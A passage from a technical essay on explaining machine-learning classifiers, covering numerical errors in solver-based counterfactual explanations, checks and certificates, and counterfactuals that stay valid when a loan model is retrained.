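For an unvaccinated 25-year-old, age alone guarantees the "yes", so the only abductive explanation under the definitions used earlier is {age}. PyXAI instead looks for minimal sets of threshold conditions, and one of its answers is "age > 5 and not vaccinated". Huang and colleagues count this as non-minimal because it includes a second feature. But it also covers unvaccinated 40-year-olds, which "age = 25" does not. Both answers are correct under their own definitions, so the number of failed minimality tests is a poor measure of how often the code is wrong.

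The tie error shows that access to the model doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation. Marques-Silva similarly concludes that formal guarantees matter only if someone can check the implemented explainers for bugs.

### Rounding near a threshold

A correctly written formula can still give a different result from the program when a value is very close to a threshold. The loan tree requires an income above 50, so a solver might return 50.000001. Many programs store numbers in a 32-bit format, in which the closest value to 50.000001 is exactly 50. Such a program would round the income to 50 and refuse the applicant.

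Nearest counterfactuals for tree ensembles are especially prone to this problem, because the shortest move into an interval ends at its edge. In *Provably Robust Model-Centric Explanations for Critical Decision-Making*, Morales, Gisolfi and colleagues (2021) use a SAT solver to explain a random forest that classifies breast tumours. They report the thresholds that a case must cross, and one explanation lists seven. They add that if a tiny change in a laboratory value would reverse the result, a doctor may want to repeat the test.

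Solvers also make rounding errors. A MILP solver accepts constraint violations within a small tolerance, and it treats a number very close to 0 as 0. In the encoding of a ReLU unit, the constraint z̃ ≤ Mδ is supposed to force the output z̃ to 0 when the unit is off. If the solver accepts δ = 0.00001 as 0 and M is 1,000, the output can be as high as 0.01, which is enough to change the decision for a case near the boundary.

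Khouna and colleagues reduced the tolerances of OCEAN's solver to 10⁻⁹ for their comparison. Their own constraint-programming method rounds each score by at most 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which they consider harmless because it is smaller than their other numerical thresholds. However, these errors can add up across trees. If 500 scores were all wrong by that amount in the same direction, the total error would be 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, which exceeds the safety margin of 10⁻⁷ that they require between the scores of the two classes. This is unlikely, since most of the errors should cancel.

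### Margins, re-runs and certificates

A margin makes the solver look for a counterfactual that clears the threshold by a set amount. If the lender's formula requires an income of at least 50.01, rounding at the sixth decimal place no longer matters. The minimum distance rises from just over 0.3 to 0.3001, and the proof no longer covers approved applicants with incomes between 50 and 50.01. A larger margin protects against larger errors but excludes more real counterfactuals. Khouna and colleagues reduced OCEAN's margin from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁷ to match their own method.

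The claim that no nearer counterfactual exists needs a margin in the opposite direction, so the solver should also count cases that fall slightly short of approval. If it still finds none within a given distance, a small rounding error can't have hidden a real counterfactual there.

The simplest check is to run the classifier on the counterfactual, as Ignatiev and colleagues did in their comparison with search methods. This shows whether the decision changes, even if the encoding has errors. If it doesn't change, the user can move the value a little further past the threshold, or exclude that point and run the solver again.

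A re-run does not confirm that the change is the smallest possible. Suppose a programmer enters the lender's debt limit in the formula as 10 instead of 20. For the applicant with income 40 and debt 30, both remaining routes to approval now appear to require a change of just over 0.4, so the solver might return an income of 81. The program approves that case, so the re-run doesn't reveal the error. A heuristic search could expose it by finding a closer approved case, with income 51 and debt 20. Comparing the formula with the program on many random cases would also help. Developers of SAT solvers use a similar technique, called fuzz testing, to look for bugs. An error may remain even if these tests find nothing.

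A certificate gives stronger evidence. Some solvers can write out a proof when they answer "unsatisfiable", and a much simpler program can check each step. This guards against bugs in the solver but not against a wrong debt limit in the formula, because the proof takes the formula as given. The translation from classifier to formula needs its own proof, which must cover ties, thresholds and rounding. Marques-Silva mentions some work on certifying explainers. Only a certified translation and a checked proof together establish that no nearer counterfactual exists for the deployed program.

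### When the lender retrains

Even a perfect proof concerns one version of the classifier. Applicants may need months to earn more or pay off debt, and the lender may retrain in the meantime. The logistic regression used earlier computes

s = 0.1 × income − 0.2 × debt − 2

and approves if s is at least 0. With an income of 40 and a debt of 30, the applicant can get approved by cutting debt to 10, which gives s = 4 − 2 − 2 = 0. Now suppose retraining changes the weight on debt from −0.2 to −0.21 and leaves everything else alone. The same case scores −0.1, and the lender refuses. A nearest counterfactual has this weakness by design, because a smaller change is enough only if the point lies right at the decision boundary.

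To prepare for retraining, the applicant could allow for a change of up to 0.01 in each weight and in the constant. The least favourable classifier is then

s = 0.09 × income − 0.21 × debt − 2.01.

| What the applicant changes | Original classifier | Any classifier in the set |
|---|---|---|
| Debt only | 10 (distance 0.40) | about 7.6 (distance 0.45) |
| Income only | 80 (distance 0.40) | about 92.3 (distance 0.52) |

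The two options were equally far at first, but cutting debt is now better because raising income depends on a large income multiplied by an uncertain weight, which requires a larger score margin. Under the original classifier, the safer debt option scores about 0.5 and the safer income option about 1.2. Requiring the same margin for every counterfactual would therefore leave some unprotected or push others farther than necessary.

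### Robustness over a set of models

A robust counterfactual is one that every model in a stated set Δ puts in the desired class. The usual optimisation problem becomes

minimise d(x, x₀) subject to f′(x) = q for every f′ in Δ,

where q is the desired class. Artelt and colleagues give this general form. In the loan example, Δ contains every classifier whose weights and constant differ from the original ones by at most 0.01.

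*Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) adds an optional condition that every model in Δ must still refuse the original case. Without it, a retrained classifier might approve the applicant with no change. The condition holds here because even the most favourable classifier in Δ gives the applicant a score of about −3.3.

### Neural networks with interval weights

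For a neural network, Jiang and colleagues replace each weight w with the interval from w − δ to w + δ, where δ is now the largest change they allow. This reverses the solver's usual task, since the input is fixed as the counterfactual under test and the weights are unknown.

The product of an unknown weight and a hidden unit's unknown output is not linear, but it has linear bounds. A ReLU output v is never negative, so if the weight is within δ of its original value w, the product lies between (w − δ)v and (w + δ)v. Jiang and colleagues add these bounds to the standard MILP encoding and minimize the final score. If the minimum before the last sigmoid is at least 0, every network in the set approves the case. With more than two classes, they compare the lowest score of the desired class with the highest score of each other class.

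This tests a given counterfactual but doesn't find one. Jiang and colleagues propose two ways to find one that passes. The first starts from an ordinary counterfactual and allows larger distances until one passes the test. The second takes the nearest recorded case that passes, and can then move it towards the applicant as long as it still passes. The second method always succeeds if the records contain such a case. Both methods return a counterfactual that is proved to be robust, but not proved to be the nearest robust one.

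An earlier paper, *Provably Robust and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks via Robust Optimisation* (2023), uses the same test and also requires the counterfactual to lie in a plausible region. Robust optimisation means minimising an objective under constraints that must hold for every condition in a given set.

Jiang and colleagues tested networks with two hidden layers of 6 to 20 units on four datasets, with 50 cases from each. They chose δ by retraining on a tenth of the new data and measuring how far the weights moved. For three ordinary methods, including one that uses MILP to find near counterfactuals, the share of counterfactuals that passed the test soon fell to zero as δ grew. ROAR, a gradient method designed for robustness, did better but stayed below 100% on two datasets. All counterfactuals passed when they came from the method based on recorded cases or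 the version that repeatedly called a MILP solver.

Counterfactuals can survive retraining even when none pass the test. A counterfactual fails if even one network in an infinite set doesn't give it the desired class, and retraining may never produce that network. Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that the test is much stricter than necessary. In another experiment, they increased δ until every robust counterfactual in a validation set survived ten actual retrainings. The δ they needed was only about the size of the weight change from retraining on 2% of the new data.

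### Sampling the weights

Marzari, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, prove that checking robustness exactly is NP-complete, and replace the exact test with sampling. They draw n networks at random from the set and run the counterfactual through each. If all n approve it, they conclude that at least a share R of the networks in the set would approve it, with confidence

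1 − Rⁿ.

If the true share of networks that approve were below R, the chance that n independently drawn networks all approve would be less than Rⁿ. For R = 99.5% and a confidence of 99.9%, the test needs 1,378 networks. (The paper once gives the remaining share, 1 − R, as 0.05, which must be a slip for 0.005.) The test only runs each network forward, so it also works for networks that can't be encoded for a solver.

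To find the largest change to the network under which a counterfactual stays valid, they start with a tiny δ and double it until the counterfactual fails on a sampled network. A binary search then narrows down the limit. They checked one result on a very small network with R set to 90%. An exact method proved that the counterfactual was robust in about 92% of the set and left the rest undecided, which is consistent with the guarantee.

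Random sampling and worst-case analysis can give very different answers. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 100 inputs, each equal to 1, and each weight can move by up to 0.01. In the worst case, all the weights move the same way and the score falls by 1. If the weights move independently at random, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.06. A counterfactual with a margin of 0.3 would almost always pass the sampling test but fail the worst-case test. Retraining can move many weights together, for example if all borrowers become riskier in a recession, and random draws rarely produce such a shift.

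### What happened after retraining

Marzari and colleagues also compared the methods by retraining networks. For each dataset, they trained a network on half the data, generated 50 counterfactuals, and then trained a new network on all the data. The table shows the share of counterfactuals that remained valid under the new network and their average L1 distance from the original cases.

| Method | Diabetes | no2 (air pollution) | SBA (business loans) | Credit |
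|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact test with MILP | 100%, 0.212 | 100%, 0.059 | 100%, 0.018 | 100%, 0.031 |
| Sampling test | 100%, 0.077 | 100%, 0.042 | 100%, 0.009 | 94%, 0.028 |
| ROAR | 14%, 0.078 | 34%, 0.074 | 78%, 0.031 | 60%, 0.047 |

Counterfactuals found with the exact test were between 1.1 and 2.8 times as far from the original inputs as those found with sampling. On Credit, the exact test avoided three failures among the 50 counterfactuals. It had no measured benefit on the other datasets.

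ROAR aims for robust counterfactuals but doesn't check that they are robust. On Diabetes, 82% of them worked on the original network, but only 14% worked on the retrained one. The share fell by only four percentage points on SBA and two on Credit, where most of the failures existed before retraining. These results don't give a general failure rate for plain nearest counterfactuals, since every method in the table tries to be robust. They also come from a single retraining per dataset.

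All the exact method's counterfactuals survived on the new networks, even though its guarantees didn't apply to them. Marzari and colleagues found that the weights had moved by 0.27, 0.07, 0.25 and 1.28 on the four datasets, while the guarantees covered only changes up to 0.11, 0.02, 0.11 and 0.05. The counterfactuals probably survived because the test had pushed them well away from the boundary.

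### Which models count as plausible?

If the new network lies outside Δ, a proof over Δ does not cover it, so the guarantee depends on the choice of Δ. Jiang and colleagues concede that after training from scratch, the weights can be arbitrarily far from the old ones. Choosing δ by trial on a validation set can give good results, but δ is then a tuning parameter and no longer a limit on how far the real network will move.

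Distance between weights is also a poor measure of how much a classifier's decisions have changed. Swapping two hidden units together with all their connections can change many weights by a large amount without changing any decision. In the logistic regression above, changing one weight by 0.01 reversed a decision.

Hamman and colleagues instead define the set by the classifier's behaviour. Their definition lets the weights change by any amount as long as the new models give the same prediction as the old one on average, with little variation for realistic cases. Marzari and colleagues prove that neither definition includes the other, so a guarantee under one does not carry over to the other. The average condition may also be too optimistic for a lender whose borrowers are changing, because the lender would then retrain the model in order to shift its predictions.

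*Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (2024) instead considers models produced by retraining under a stated range of settings. A counterfactual is robust at level 90%, for example, if a randomly drawn retrained model has at least a 90% chance of accepting it. The formula 1 − Rⁿ applies here too, so 29 retrained models that all accept a counterfactual would give about 95% confidence in that level. This definition doesn't require measuring distances between weights, and it also works for forests, where retraining can change every tree's thresholds and shape. It still assumes that the next retraining will resemble the simulated ones.

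An exact solver could also use such models. A lender could retrain a forest ten times, write a characteristic formula for each version, and have the solver find the nearest case that all ten approve. The combined formula would be about ten times as long. The result would be a proved minimum for those ten forests, but because the solver fitted it to them, the lender would need to test it on further retrained forests to estimate how often a new version would approve it.

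Artelt and colleagues wrote in 2026 that robustness to model changes had recently received significant attention, citing Marzari and colleagues and a 2025 publication by Leofante and Wicker. But they say it is unknown how robustness affects the difficulty of finding counterfactuals. Khouna and colleagues leave robustness to future work and expect it to require trading off several objectives, since a safer counterfactual is usually farther away.

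A lender can also avoid the problem by promising to use the old classifier to judge the applicant's next application if it arrives within a fixed period, such as a year. The original proof still applies, and the applicant doesn't have to make a larger change to allow for retraining. The lender bears the risk instead, because it may have to approve a loan that its newer classifier would refuse.
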